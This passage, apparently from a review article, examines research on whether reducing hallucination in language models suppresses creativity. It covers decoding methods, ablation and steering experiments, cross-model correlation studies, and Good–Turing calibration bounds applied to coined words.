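| Model | Verification, NeoCoder | DoLa, NeoCoder | Retrieval, NeoCoder | Verification, CS4 | DoLa, CS4 |
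|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | up to +12.5 | −2.5 to −1 | −3 to +1.5 | +5 to +8 | down to −8 |
| LLaMA 8B | +2 to +4 | −1 to −0.5 | down to −5 | +5 to +8 | −3 to −2 |
| LLaMA 70B | not stated | −1 to −0.5 | up to +3 | not tested | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | −3 to +2 | −2.5 to +3 | −2.5 to +2.5 | +2 | −3 to −2 |
| Qwen-Coder 7B | +2 to +4 | −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 to +1.5 | not tested | not tested |

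Convergent creativity barely changed under any of the methods. These methods reduce errors elsewhere, but Banerjee and colleagues didn't measure hallucination in these runs, so we don't know how many more or fewer errors accompanied each change in creativity.

### How much of this is noise

The NeoCoder percentages are relative changes to small baseline scores. Lu and colleagues measured divergent scores without constraints of about 5% for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and CodeGemma-7B. If LLaMA 1B started near 5%, its 12.5% gain is about 0.6 of a percentage point. On 199 problems, that is about five more programs in which one of four techniques is new. A 1% fall, typical of DoLa on the larger models, would mean losing less than one new technique across all 199 problems.

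Scores on this benchmark can swing much more than that. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 correct its own programs, which is fairly close to self-verification, its divergent score fell from 6.04% to 4.42% with three constraints (a relative change of −27%) and rose from 3.70% to 5.47% with four (+48%). Averaging three runs reduces such noise but doesn't remove it, and Banerjee and colleagues report no error bars. They describe retrieval as having no effect and DoLa as suppressing creativity, even though retrieval's largest drop on NeoCoder was twice DoLa's. The case that DoLa suppresses creativity depends on how consistently its changes were negative, not on their size.

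This measure can also miss new techniques. Lu and colleagues identify techniques using a prompt with a fixed list of 34, including "if statement", "sorting" and "misc". A program with an original algorithm could score zero, while a broken program with an unnecessary linked list could score well. Lu and colleagues multiply each program's divergent and convergent scores so that new techniques count only in correct programs, but Banerjee and colleagues report the two scores separately.

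The retrieval result is probably best read as a test of one search system. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that their documents matched the problems poorly, because the problems are framed as short stories and the tutorials aren't, but they didn't measure the quality of the retrieved passages. Relevant documents might give a model unfamiliar methods to try or pull it toward the methods they describe.

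### Do distinct n-grams measure novelty?

The CS4 changes are less likely to be pure noise, because each story contains hundreds of n-grams. But they are probably not changes in novelty.

In the sentence "the rain fell and the rain fell", four of the six 2-grams are distinct, as are four of the five 3-grams and all four 4-grams, so it scores about 0.53. "The rain fell and then it stopped" scores 1, though neither sentence is original. A story made entirely of clichés can also score 1 if it never repeats itself, as can a random string of words, while a writer who coins a phrase and returns to it loses points. The formula doesn't compare the text with anything written before, which measuring novelty requires. Even measures that do are imperfect, as the expert ratings collected by Saakyan and colleagues show. *GENIE* (2026) tries to measure novelty in finer detail, using features of creative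 writing.

Length also affects diversity scores, since longer texts usually repeat more. Atmakuru and colleagues asked for about 500 words and got median lengths between 488 and 843, depending on the model. Verification could raise the diversity score by making stories shorter or by removing repeated phrases in the second draft. Banerjee and colleagues don't report story lengths. They suggest that asking questions leads a model to explore more alternatives, but acknowledge that they didn't isolate the cause. A second draft written without verification questions would be a useful control.

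The conclusion also depends on which measures are labeled creativity. Atmakuru and colleagues treat distinct n-grams as a measure of diversity only, and they base their creativity scores on coherence and constraint satisfaction, which Banerjee and colleagues call convergent creativity. None of the methods changed creativity much by the benchmark's definition.

### Why DoLa might reduce variety

Banerjee and colleagues propose that early layers hold more exploratory possibilities, and that DoLa suppresses these by subtracting early-layer predictions. To test this, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to predict from a partly written program whether the result would be divergently creative. Probes on early layers predicted this better than probes on later layers.

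They then tried to reverse the effect. They took the five layers whose activity best predicted creativity and the five that predicted it worst, and added this to DoLa's score for each token:

0.5 × (sum of log q over the five best layers) − 0.5 × (sum of log q over the five worst layers)

Divergent creativity rose in LLaMA and Qwen-Coder without a loss of convergent creativity, though the CS4 test used only LLaMA 8B. Qwen-Coder benefited from probes trained on its own programs but not from probes trained on LLaMA's.

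This is suggestive, but a layer can predict creativity without causing it. If the subtracted layers are the more confident ones, the reversal also evens out the odds among the allowed tokens, which makes the output more random. Boosting randomly chosen layers would help rule out this added randomness as the explanation, but the paper reports no such test. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* tests causation more directly by ablating or steering the components linked to creativity.

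DoLa's cutoff could explain the drop more simply. Banerjee and colleagues let the unmodified model sample from every token, however unlikely, while DoLa removes the unlikely ones before contrasting layers. In the earlier example, the two tokens of *sendspotting* had probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. If the top token at each point has a probability of 0.2, DoLa excludes anything below 0.02, so the model can't write the word. Applying only the cutoff to the unmodified model would show how much of the drop the cutoff causes.

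Repetition could also explain the CS4 result. Chuang and colleagues noticed that DoLa sometimes repeats earlier sentences, and added a penalty for it. Banerjee and colleagues don't list such a penalty among their settings, and repeated sentences directly lower the distinct n-gram score.

Layer contrast does not always involve the early layers. For TruthfulQA, Chuang and colleagues got their best results by contrasting the final layer with other upper layers. A similar method they cite, Autocontrastive Decoding, was designed to make small models' output more diverse, and it increased hallucinations.

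He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) provide some support in *Shakespearean Sparks* for the idea that variety declines through the layers. They sampled 50 answers per question from each layer of four LLaMA models, using trivia and search questions with at least three accepted answers. They measured hallucination as the share of wrong answers and creativity as the number of distinct correct ones. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, increased both. When they weighted creativity and accuracy equally, an early or middle layer often scored higher than the last. In LLaMA 2-7B, for instance, they favored layer 8 of 32.

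However, this definition excludes invention, because any answer outside the accepted list counts as a hallucination. Some of the accepted answers may also just be different names for the same thing. He and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is narrow. They describe a trade-off between getting questions wrong and finding several right answers, which is only weak evidence about coined words or metaphors.

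### An older trade-off in sampling

Restricting the choice of tokens had a much larger effect in an earlier study. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, started from nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough of them for their combined probability to reach p. They reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. "Samuel Witwer's father is" can't yet be false, but "a Lutheran minister" can make it so. Their factual-nucleus sampling therefore shrinks p as a sentence goes on:

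p_t = max(ω, p·λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ is the rate of decay and ω is a floor. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the limit is 0.9 for the first token, about 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth on. It resets at the start of each sentence. A coined word would have a better chance of being chosen at the start of a sentence than at the end, where a writer might want it for emphasis.

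These results are for a 1.3-billion-parameter model given factually correct prompts. Diversity is the share of distinct 4-grams across ten continuations of each prompt.

| Sampling | Wrong names | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Always the likeliest token | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

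With the lower floor, diversity fell by more than a third, a far bigger change than any in Banerjee and colleagues' results. Some of that drop may not be a loss, since a sample of Wikipedia articles scored 0.767, below the starting value. The error measure also creates part of the trade-off, because it counts every name missing from the relevant Wikipedia article as wrong, which would include any invented name.

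Lee and colleagues also tried changing the weights by continuing training on Wikipedia. They put the article's title before each sentence and trained the model to predict only the second half of the sentence. With ordinary nucleus sampling, this cut the smaller model's share of wrong names from 52.4% to 31.6%, while diversity fell only from 0.88 to 0.81. Training removed about twice as many errors as factual-nucleus sampling with the lower floor, and reduced diversity by about a fifth as much. A model with 530 billion parameters lost more diversity, falling from 0.90 to 0.68, while its share of wrong names fell from 33.3% to 18.3%.

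## Whether invention and error share a source inside the model

Limiting which tokens a model can choose removes unusual words along with wrong ones, so it lowers variety whether or not they share a source inside the model. A deeper explanation for the trade-off would be that the same internal computations produce both inventions and errors.

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether invention and error share a source inside the model. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer and colleagues switched off the parts of two models that contributed to story writing, and the models then got more trivia questions right. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues scored invention and error in the same answers from 79 models and found that more invention usually went with less error.

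### Switching off the parts that write stories

Glazer and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each layer of these models contains a few dozen attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a larger block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The heads and the MLP all add their output to a running total called the residual stream. The researchers treated each head as one component and split each MLP into quarters, because removing a whole MLP did too much damage. This gave 1,152 components in Llama and 896 in Qwen.

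To switch a component off, they used mean ablation:

a_c(x) ← average of a_c(x′) over reference texts x′

Here a_c(x) is what component c adds to the residual stream on text x. After the replacement, the component still adds something typical but no longer responds to the text. Setting its output to zero would also remove its usual contribution, which could disrupt later layers for unrelated reasons.

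The experiment had four steps:

1. Ablate one component at a time while the model writes stories for two benchmarks. In Creative Short Story, the model gets three words and writes up to five sentences that avoid the obvious plot. A surprise score measures how far the meaning shifts from one sentence to the next. The other benchmark is CS4, with GPT-4 as the judge of creativity.
2. Rank the components by how much each score drops, average the two ranks, and keep the top ten.
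3. Ablate each of the ten while the model answers questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. An answer counts only if it exactly matches an accepted one.
4. Do the same with 200 randomly chosen components as a control.

Several of the top ten ablations raised accuracy on both question sets far more than the random ablations did. The answers stayed about the same length, and the models' perplexity on ordinary text barely changed (from 6.50 to 6.51 in Qwen), so the ablations had not done general damage to the models.

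The paper shows only those of the top ten components whose accuracy gains beat the control, but luck is still an unlikely explanation for those gains. If a random component has about a 1 in 200 chance of beating all 200 controls, ten random components would produce 0.05 such results on average, whereas the paper gives examples of corrected answers for four components in Llama and five in Qwen. Any components it leaves out rank among the most important for stories, yet switching them off did not improve accuracy by more than a random ablation might. If there are any, at least some of what supports story writing has little to do with errors.

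The random components are also a weak comparison. Researchers can remove many attention heads from a model with little effect, so most random ablations would hardly change accuracy, but the top ten were selected because they have a large effect on the model's output. A better control would use components that matter just as much to another kind of writing, such as summaries.

The corrected answers don't look much like suppressed inventions, either. Qwen first named Italy, the winner, as the host of the 2006 World Cup, then changed its answer to Germany. Asked for the decade in which the New Model Army was created, it changed "1645" to "1640s". Asked what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of, it changed "clothing" to "skirt". Its original answers to the last two questions were true but at the wrong level of detail, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from following the question more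 closely.

### Steering toward and away from creativity

Glazer and colleagues also changed the models' activity with a steering vector. For 50 sets of three words, they had each model write one story from the benchmark's creative prompt and another from a plain prompt. The creative prompt for *petrol*, *diesel* and *pump*, for example, rules out a story about filling up a car. The vector v is the average activity in the residual stream during the creative stories minus the average during the plain ones. While the model writes, the method adds a multiple of v at every token:

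h̃_t = h_t + α·v

where h_t is the residual stream at token t in one chosen layer. A positive α pushes the model toward creative writing and a negative one pushes it away. These are the results at the two extremes and without steering, with accuracy measured on TriviaQA:

| α | Llama accuracy | Llama surprise | Qwen accuracy | Qwen surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
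| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

The accuracy losses at α = +2 are limited evidence of a shared source, because any large push away from a model's normal activity might damage its recall. Qwen lost 11 points of accuracy while surprise rose by 5%. Steering with an unrelated vector would test whether such damage explains the loss, but the paper uses its unrelated vector only to compare directions. Damage less easily explains the results at α = −2, where accuracy rose by 4 points in Llama and 5 in Qwen while surprise fell by about a quarter in both.

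In the test most like factuality training, Glazer and colleagues used a second vector, built from the models' correct and incorrect trivia answers. They steered the models toward correct answers during the Alternative Uses Task and the Divergent Association Task, which asks for words as unrelated to each other as possible. All four scores fell, three of them by 5% or less. Qwen's score on the Divergent Association Task fell the most, from 68.1 to 60.7 (11%).

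They then compared the creativity vector, which points from plain to creative stories, with the hallucination vector, which points from correct to incorrect answers. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between these two was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. As a control, they used a vector for positive against negative sentiment in film reviews, and described its similarity to the other two as near zero or negative. It was close to zero in Llama, but in Qwen it was −0.46 with the creativity vector and −0.39 with the hallucination vector, so a supposedly unrelated concept can overlap with both. This overlap explains little of the similarity between the two vectors, since removing the sentiment direction from both in Qwen would lower it only from 0.74 to about 0.69. Other shared features could explain more.

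Predictability is a likely confound in the overlap between the two vectors. Wrong answers tend to come from harder questions, where the model is less sure of the next token. The creative prompts forbid the obvious story, so their next tokens are probably harder to predict as well. Both vectors might therefore partly track the model's uncertainty, in which case their overlap would be better evidence of pressure toward low perplexity than of a common source of invention and falsehood.

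Steering along a shared direction may also do little to control errors. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tests steering in seven models along directions that detect hallucination, and reports that a direction's ability to detect hallucination does not make it able to correct it. Glazer and colleagues' steering results are therefore better evidence than the cosine similarities.

### Other explanations for the overlap

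A change of style can lower truthfulness even when nobody asks for invention. In *StyliTruth*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model toward the style of Shakespeare or of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. In one example, a model steered toward Shakespeare was asked about birds that can add as well as humans, and it said that parrots, magpies and canaries have some skill at addition. The creativity vector may also be partly a style vector, because it comes from comparing two ways of writing about the same words.

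Shen and colleagues traced the problem to attention heads that responded to both style and truth. In those heads, they removed the overlap with the style directions from the truth directions, then steered along both. With the *Dream of the Red Chamber* style, about 68% of answers were both truthful and informative when the steering was effectively off. Steering for both style and truth without removing the overlap lowered this to 32%, and removing it brought the figure back up to 50%, recovering half of the loss. Most of the reported percentages are multiples of 1/72, so the test probably had only 72 questions. Even so, the result suggests that an overlap inside a model can be reduced without retraining.

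In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro and colleagues strengthened weights instead of ablating them. They chose the weights that mattered on creative prompts but not on plain ones, in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 3.1 percentage points on average. They then left out the weights that mattered most on a sample of MMLU questions, which roughly halved the number they strengthened, but accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points.

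The researchers conclude that divergent thinking and factual reasoning are not separable in the weights. The second result does not fit that conclusion well. If the harm came from strengthening weights that both abilities use, leaving those weights out should have reduced it. The method may be poor at finding the weights that matter, a possibility the researchers leave open. Strengthening an equal number of random weights would show whether almost any change of this size lowers scores by a few points.

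Errors may also have a source unrelated to creativity. *H-Neurons* (2025) identifies a set of neurons, typically fewer than 0.1% of the total, whose activity predicts hallucination. It hypothesizes that these neurons drive over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user's request even at the expense of truth. On this view, a model hallucinates because it answers when it should abstain. The trivia tests of Glazer and colleagues can't detect this, because the prompt requires a word or phrase and the scoring gives no credit for abstaining.

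### Scoring invention and error in the same answer

Tang and colleagues compared 79 models without modifying them. They gave each model the same 80 prompts, collected one answer per prompt, and scored every answer for both imagination and hallucination. The prompts specify what the model may make up, which makes it possible to distinguish permitted invention from unsupported content.

In one story task, for example, Priya remembers left and right by touch and the marble floor has raised cracks, according to the fact sheet. One model had Priya feel the cracks and use them as a map to the exit. This plan isn't on the sheet, but the sheet supports everything it relies on, so the answer scored high on imagination with no sign of hallucination. In another story, Otto can identify coins by their weight. A model had him use this ability to tell that the coins came from a particular spice stall,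 which nothing on the sheet supports.

The benchmark covers seven kinds of imagination, such as storytelling and analogy, and ten kinds of hallucination, such as unsupported detail and wrong citations. Fixed formulas combine measurements like the rarity of an idea or the share of supported claims, so no judge model is involved. Each imagination score comes in three versions, which the paper calls views:

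- Raw: the combined measurements, R.
- Gated: R × g, where the support gate g runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answer keeps to what the prompt allows.
- Residual: R × g − β·H, where H is the average raw hallucination score on the same task and β is a fixed coefficient. Results below 0 or above 1 are set to those limits.

In a hypothetical example, multiplying a raw score of 0.8 by a gate of 0.5 gives a gated score of 0.4. If H is 0.5 and β is 0.2, subtracting their product from the gated score gives a residual score of 0.3. The residual view applies a matching subtraction to the hallucination scores.

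Tang and colleagues then correlated the kinds of imagination with the kinds of hallucination across the 79 models. They left out one kind of hallucination, leaving 7 × 9 pairings in each of three views, or 189 correlations. They counted a correlation only if it was significant in all three of their tests, each corrected for the number of comparisons. The first tested the plain correlation, the second held constant any measurement used to calculate both scores, and the third held general ability constant. Their measure of general ability was a model's score on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, or, for models without an Arena score, the model's average on the other kinds of imagination.

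Of the 189 correlations, 23 passed the significance threshold, and 22 of those were negative. In the gated view, for example, grounded storytelling and unsupported detail had a correlation of −0.66. Many of the 23 are the same pairing in different views, so they cover only ten of the 63 distinct pairings. The one positive correlation, +0.27, was between analogy and unsupported detail, and Tang and colleagues dismiss it as an artifact of the threshold. Most of the other pairings were weakly correlated, with a median between −0.10 and −0.14 depending on the view.

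They also calculated the correlation across models for each prompt separately. Scores varied enough to do this for 55 of the 80 prompts, and all 55 correlations were negative, with a median of −0.63. They conclude that imagination works against hallucination and does not derive from it.

### Whether the scoring creates the negative link

The gate can produce a negative correlation by itself. Suppose two equally unusual answers both have raw scores of 0.8, but one is fully supported and the other half supported. The gate leaves the first score at 0.8 and cuts the second to 0.4, and the half-supported answer also gets the higher hallucination score. Across many such pairs, imagination would appear to fall as hallucination rises, even though every answer was equally inventive.

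The residual view is supposed to remove any link that the scoring creates, but it can make one stronger. Suppose imagination and hallucination are unrelated and vary equally. Subtracting a fraction β of each from the other produces a correlation of

−2β/(1 + β²)

which is about −0.38 when β is 0.2. The actual scores average several kinds of hallucination and have limits at 0 and 1, so the effect in the study could be smaller. The subtraction is a fair correction only if fabrication was inflating the imagination scores to begin with.

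That leaves the raw view, where six correlations passed, all negative and between −0.51 and −0.60. These are the study's best answer to the objection, but they don't fully answer it, because the raw story score still includes evidence that the story keeps to its facts, even though it leaves out the multiplication by g. The raw view is also the least stable. When Tang and colleagues removed one provider's models at a time, the share of raw-view results that survived fell as low as 17%, and they write that this view "carries no claim on its own".

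The control for shared measurements doesn't help much, because it removes only identical ones, and the strongest results had none. Measurements with different names can still be near opposites, such as the share of claims with support and the rate of mismatched citations. Tang and colleagues come close to conceding this when they describe the strongest pairings as "a single operation read from two sides". A model that keeps to the fact sheet will do well both on a score that rewards doing so and on one that penalizes departing from it.

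Human ratings offer a check that doesn't depend on the formulas. Two annotators rated 6,640 answers for imagination and unsupported content, on scales from 0 to 4. The automatic scores correlated with their average ratings at 0.72 for imagination and 0.69 for hallucination, so the benchmark measures something that people recognize. But across models, the two human ratings correlated at only −0.14 (confidence interval −0.37 to +0.11), compared with −0.41 for the automatic scores. A single rating may be too coarse to detect the link, or much of the −0.41 may come from the formulas.

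### One model pushed, or many models compared

Even if the negative link is real, it doesn't contradict the steering results, because Glazer and colleagues changed one model at a time, while Tang and colleagues compared different models. The table below gives hypothetical scores for three models, each in a cautious and an adventurous setting.

| Model | Invention, cautious | Error, cautious | Invention, adventurous | Error, adventurous |
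|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| Middling | 40 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Strong | 60 | 10 | 70 | 20 |

All three models make more errors when they are more inventive, and a steering experiment would show this trade-off in each. But in either setting, the stronger models invent more and make fewer errors, so a study that tests each model once would find a perfect negative correlation between invention and error. Tang and colleagues call their result "a within-model regularity", but they have only one answer from each model to each prompt, and all their correlations are across models.

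General ability could produce this pattern, and it seems to matter for the overall scores. The correlation between models' total imagination and total hallucination shrank from −0.41 to −0.09 when Tang and colleagues held ability constant. That drop may exaggerate the role of ability, since for some models the ability estimate is itself an average of imagination scores. Holding answer length or release date constant made almost no difference. Controlling for ability weakened the correlations between individual measures less. In the raw view, the correlation between storytelling and unsupported detail went from −0.60 to −0.51, and the correlation between counterfactual reasoning and impossible logic went from −0.56 to −0.39.

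Tang and colleagues also found no clear difference between frontier models and the rest on either score. This is weak evidence against ability as the cause, because they sorted the models by release date and product position. GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, is in the frontier group, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is not.

However, models' general ability has too little influence on imagination and hallucination scores to explain the median correlation of −0.63 between them on single prompts. Differences between prompts account for 74.5% of the variance in imagination scores, and consistent differences between models for only 0.41%. The remaining 25% or so reflects how a particular model did on a particular prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, a model's general ability therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variance in imagination scores. The paper's reliability figures imply about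 4% for hallucination.

Something about the individual answers must be responsible. The scoring formulas could be the cause, or a careless answer might do badly on both scores. Some models may also suit some prompts better than others, and then the invented table would apply to each prompt separately, with the top model changing from prompt to prompt. Tang and colleagues would need several answers from each model to the same prompt to tell these explanations apart.

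Rerunning 43 of the models at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness in sampling, strengthened the overall correlation from −0.33 to −0.72. Random variation in sampling therefore doesn't drive the overall link, which leaves lasting differences between models or the scoring itself as possible explanations.

The two studies also define creativity differently. The surprise score rises with any large shift in meaning between sentences, whether or not it makes sense in the story, while Tang and colleagues reward novelty that the prompt supports. The standard definition of creativity requires value as well as novelty, so a high surprise score alone doesn't meet it. These definitions push the results in opposite directions, because the surprise score can rise as errors increase, while a score that requires support from the prompt will tend to fall. Neither study counted coined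 words or metaphors.

### What the results would mean for training

Neither study trained a model. If Glazer and colleagues are right, a factuality reward that weakens the components they found will also make stories less surprising. But their interventions apply the same change to every prompt, while training can teach a model to treat a trivia question and a story request differently. They likewise propose future models that separate factual and creative modes more clearly. Training can also reduce errors by encouraging abstention, which their trivia tests leave out.

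The results of Yu and colleagues are consistent with invention and error sharing a source or having separate ones. If they share a source, training on factual tasks alone should make creative writing worse, as it did in their experiments. But creative writing improved instead of declining when they also rewarded good writing, so a trade-off found with one reward may not appear with another.

A more direct test would use the steering vector. Researchers could have two copies of a model, one trained with a factuality reward and one without, write stories. If the reward suppresses creativity through the shared direction, the first copy's activity during the stories should be shifted along −v relative to the second's. If the shift appears only when the first copy answers factual questions, training has separated invention from error.

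Tang and colleagues' findings don't imply that factuality training will make a model more imaginative. In the invented table, such training might move the middling model toward the strong one's scores, with more invention and fewer errors. It could equally move the model from its adventurous setting to its cautious one, which would also reduce errors. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a causal account would require fine-tuning that selectively reduces one kind of imagination or hallucination. Researchers could collect several answers to each prompt before and after such training to see which way the model had moved.

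## Calibration, abstention and the probability of new words

A model can also become more cautious because its training rewards it for recognizing what it doesn't know. Whether this discourages new words depends on which probabilities the training calibrates. A model whose output matches the frequencies of human text has to use new words about as often as people do. Calibrating a model's confidence to its chance of being right should also leave coinages mostly unaffected, because a proposed new word has no right answer. Training can suppress new words if it reduces errors by moving away from the frequencies of human text, or if graders mark new words as mistakes.

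### Matching text and matching truth

A language model's output is calibrated to text if the things it writes with a given probability appear about that often in human writing. Its confidence is calibrated to truth if, for example, about 80% of the answers it is 80% sure of are correct.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a short argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for why pretraining pushes a model's probabilities toward matching frequencies in text. Suppose a model gives too much total probability to the strings it scores as likely. Scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would lower the average surprisal of human text, which pretraining minimizes. If no such rescaling lowers it further, the total probability of those strings must already match their frequency in the text.

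### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model calibrated to text has to state some falsehoods, even if its training data contains none. One of their examples is the claim that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People post many claims like this, so a model that predicts text well must assign some probability to new ones. But it can't learn from its training data what a stranger ate on some other day, so nearly all the new claims of this kind that it writes will be false.

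With a probability of at least 99%, their simplest bound is

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300·(facts/possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents, each containing one fact, and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. If half of all lunch posts appear only once, about half of a calibrated model's lunch posts will be false. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to questions and to models that can abstain. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

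M is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next item drawn will be one that the sample doesn't contain. To see why it works, take one item out of the sample. If it appears nowhere else, it would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. The share of items like this is therefore a good guide to how often further items will be new. In symbols, if item i has probability pᵢ, the expected share of once-seen items is

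Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

which is exactly the chance that a draw is missing from n − 1 earlier draws.

The proof then works roughly like this:

1. The once-seen facts show how much of the true text the training data has missed.
2. A calibrated model has to give about that much probability to statements it has never seen.
3. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

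The third step depends on what Kalai and Vempala call regularity, which in its simplest form means that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. They therefore exclude facts that follow a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger. They see no statistical reason for a model to get those wrong.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming calibration. They define innovation as any probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, and prove that it almost always brings hallucination. Suppose at most 1,000 statements are true and a million remain unseen. A model that gives any unseen statement a positive probability has at least a 99.9% chance of giving some probability to a falsehood. If it puts 10% of its probability on unseen statements, with 95% confidence at least 9.8 of those 10 percentage points are on false ones.

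This result appears to prove that novelty and falsehood are inseparable largely because of how it defines its terms. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it, and everything else counts as a hallucination. A metaphor that this source could not have produced therefore counts as a hallucination, however good it is.

Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment in which the link held. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of output missing from the training data closely tracked the share that judges said wasn't a review. But these models chose each word based on at most the six words before it, so much of their new text was probably garbled. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on meaning could reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

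### The same estimate applied to words

Linguists use the Good–Turing estimate to measure productivity, which is how readily speakers form new words with a pattern such as the suffix *-ness*. Nikolaev, Chuang and Baayen (2025), in *Analyzing Finnish Inflectional Classes through Discriminative Lexicon and Deep Learning Models*, describe a measure that Baayen introduced in 1992:

P = V₁/N

Here N is the total number of occurrences of words with the pattern in a corpus, and V₁ is the number of those words that occur exactly once. If *-ness* words occur 10,000 times and 50 appear only once, P is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. About one in 200 further uses of *-ness* should then be a word that the corpus doesn't contain.

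The link between productivity and Good–Turing estimation is well established, but extending it to hallucination is an inference from the shared formula, not a published result. The two cases compare as follows.

| | Arbitrary facts | Words with one suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Count of once-seen items | Facts that appear once | Words that appear once |
| Divided by | All appearances of facts | All uses of the suffix |
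| Estimates the chance that | The next true statement is unseen | The next use of the suffix is an unseen word |
| What a model can learn about unseen items | Almost nothing | The rule for forming them |
| Likely result of matching the text | False statements | New words, many of them well formed |

If the inference is right, a model that closely matches human text will use an unseen word in about 0.5% of its uses of *-ness*, and a model that never does so is miscalibrated. Das and Srivastava support part of this by proving that a calibrated model must give unseen items some probability whenever the source can still produce them. This step doesn't rely on the assumption that truth and falsehood look alike, but it doesn't guarantee a rate of 0.5%.

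The bound on falsehoods needs far more data to be useful than the estimate does. With 50 once-seen facts among 10,000, M is 0.5%, but the term 7/√n is 7%, so the bound guarantees nothing. Even if the other terms were zero, an M of 0.5% would guarantee some hallucination only if n exceeded about two million.

The more important difference is that word formation follows rules. Kalai and colleagues have a more general bound that helps here. They imagine using the model to sort strings into valid ones and errors, in a test where half the strings are valid and the rest are random errors. They then prove that

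error rate when writing ≥ 2·(error rate when sorting) − (valid strings/possible errors) − miscalibration

If a model can learn a pattern that separates valid strings from errors, it will missort few of them, and the bound no longer implies that it must make many mistakes. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives spelling as an example of something models learn well. Regular word formation should be more like spelling than like arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch.

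Nikolaev and colleagues offer some evidence that models can learn such rules. They trained models on 55,271 inflected forms of Finnish nouns and tested them on held-out forms. The models did far better on unseen forms from productive classes than from unproductive ones. But in models that produced forms and took word frequency into account, accuracy depended mainly on frequency and had little or no relation to productivity. Inflecting a known noun is also much easier than coining a useful word. A new word can follow the rules of English, as *sendspottingness* does, and still be one that few people would want to use.

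### New to the corpus or new to the language

A word that appears only once in a corpus may not be new. Pierrehumbert and Granell (2018), in *On hapax legomena and morphological productivity*, studied 133 word beginnings and endings in a copy of Wikipedia with 1.24 billion words. They drew random samples of about three million words and found that a typical word appearing once in a sample appeared 88 times in the full copy. Some of these words were technical terms such as *interaural*, which recur in articles on a single subject. Others were proper names, few of which Wikipedia's editors are likely to have invented.

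These words violate Good–Turing's assumption that each word has the same probability throughout the text. Counting them still worked as a measure of productivity, explaining more than 80% of the variation in how many very rare words each prefix or suffix formed. But a model could match the estimate partly by using existing rare words rather than coining new ones.

The measure also depends on how often people repeat common words, which is the main objection in *Probabilistic Method of Measuring Linguistic Productivity* (2023). Suppose *happiness* accounts for 8,000 of the 10,000 uses of *-ness*. Leaving out *happiness* would raise P from 0.5% to 2.5%, even though people would be no more likely to coin new words.

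Even celebrated writers may coin words rarely. *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity* (2025) compares what the novelist Thomas Mann wrote with what he had read, looking at several German word-forming patterns such as *-bar* and *-los*. His reading contained 2,585 different words with these patterns. His writing contained only 43 that he had neither read nor written before, fewer than two a year. Patterns with more words in his reading also produced more new words (rank correlation 0.95). A model that matched human text would therefore keep coining words, but not often.

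### Reducing errors by giving up calibration

If calibration to text forces a model to make errors, making it less calibrated could reduce them. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) made models less calibrated by repeating some training examples. They fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2, which are small by current standards, on synthetic biographies and controlled how many facts appeared only once.

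In one T5 run, where 27.65% of the facts appeared once, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on prompts asking for a particular fact stayed about the same. They argue that repetition makes the model overconfident about some facts, so it draws less often on uncertain ones, where truths and falsehoods look alike. In the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

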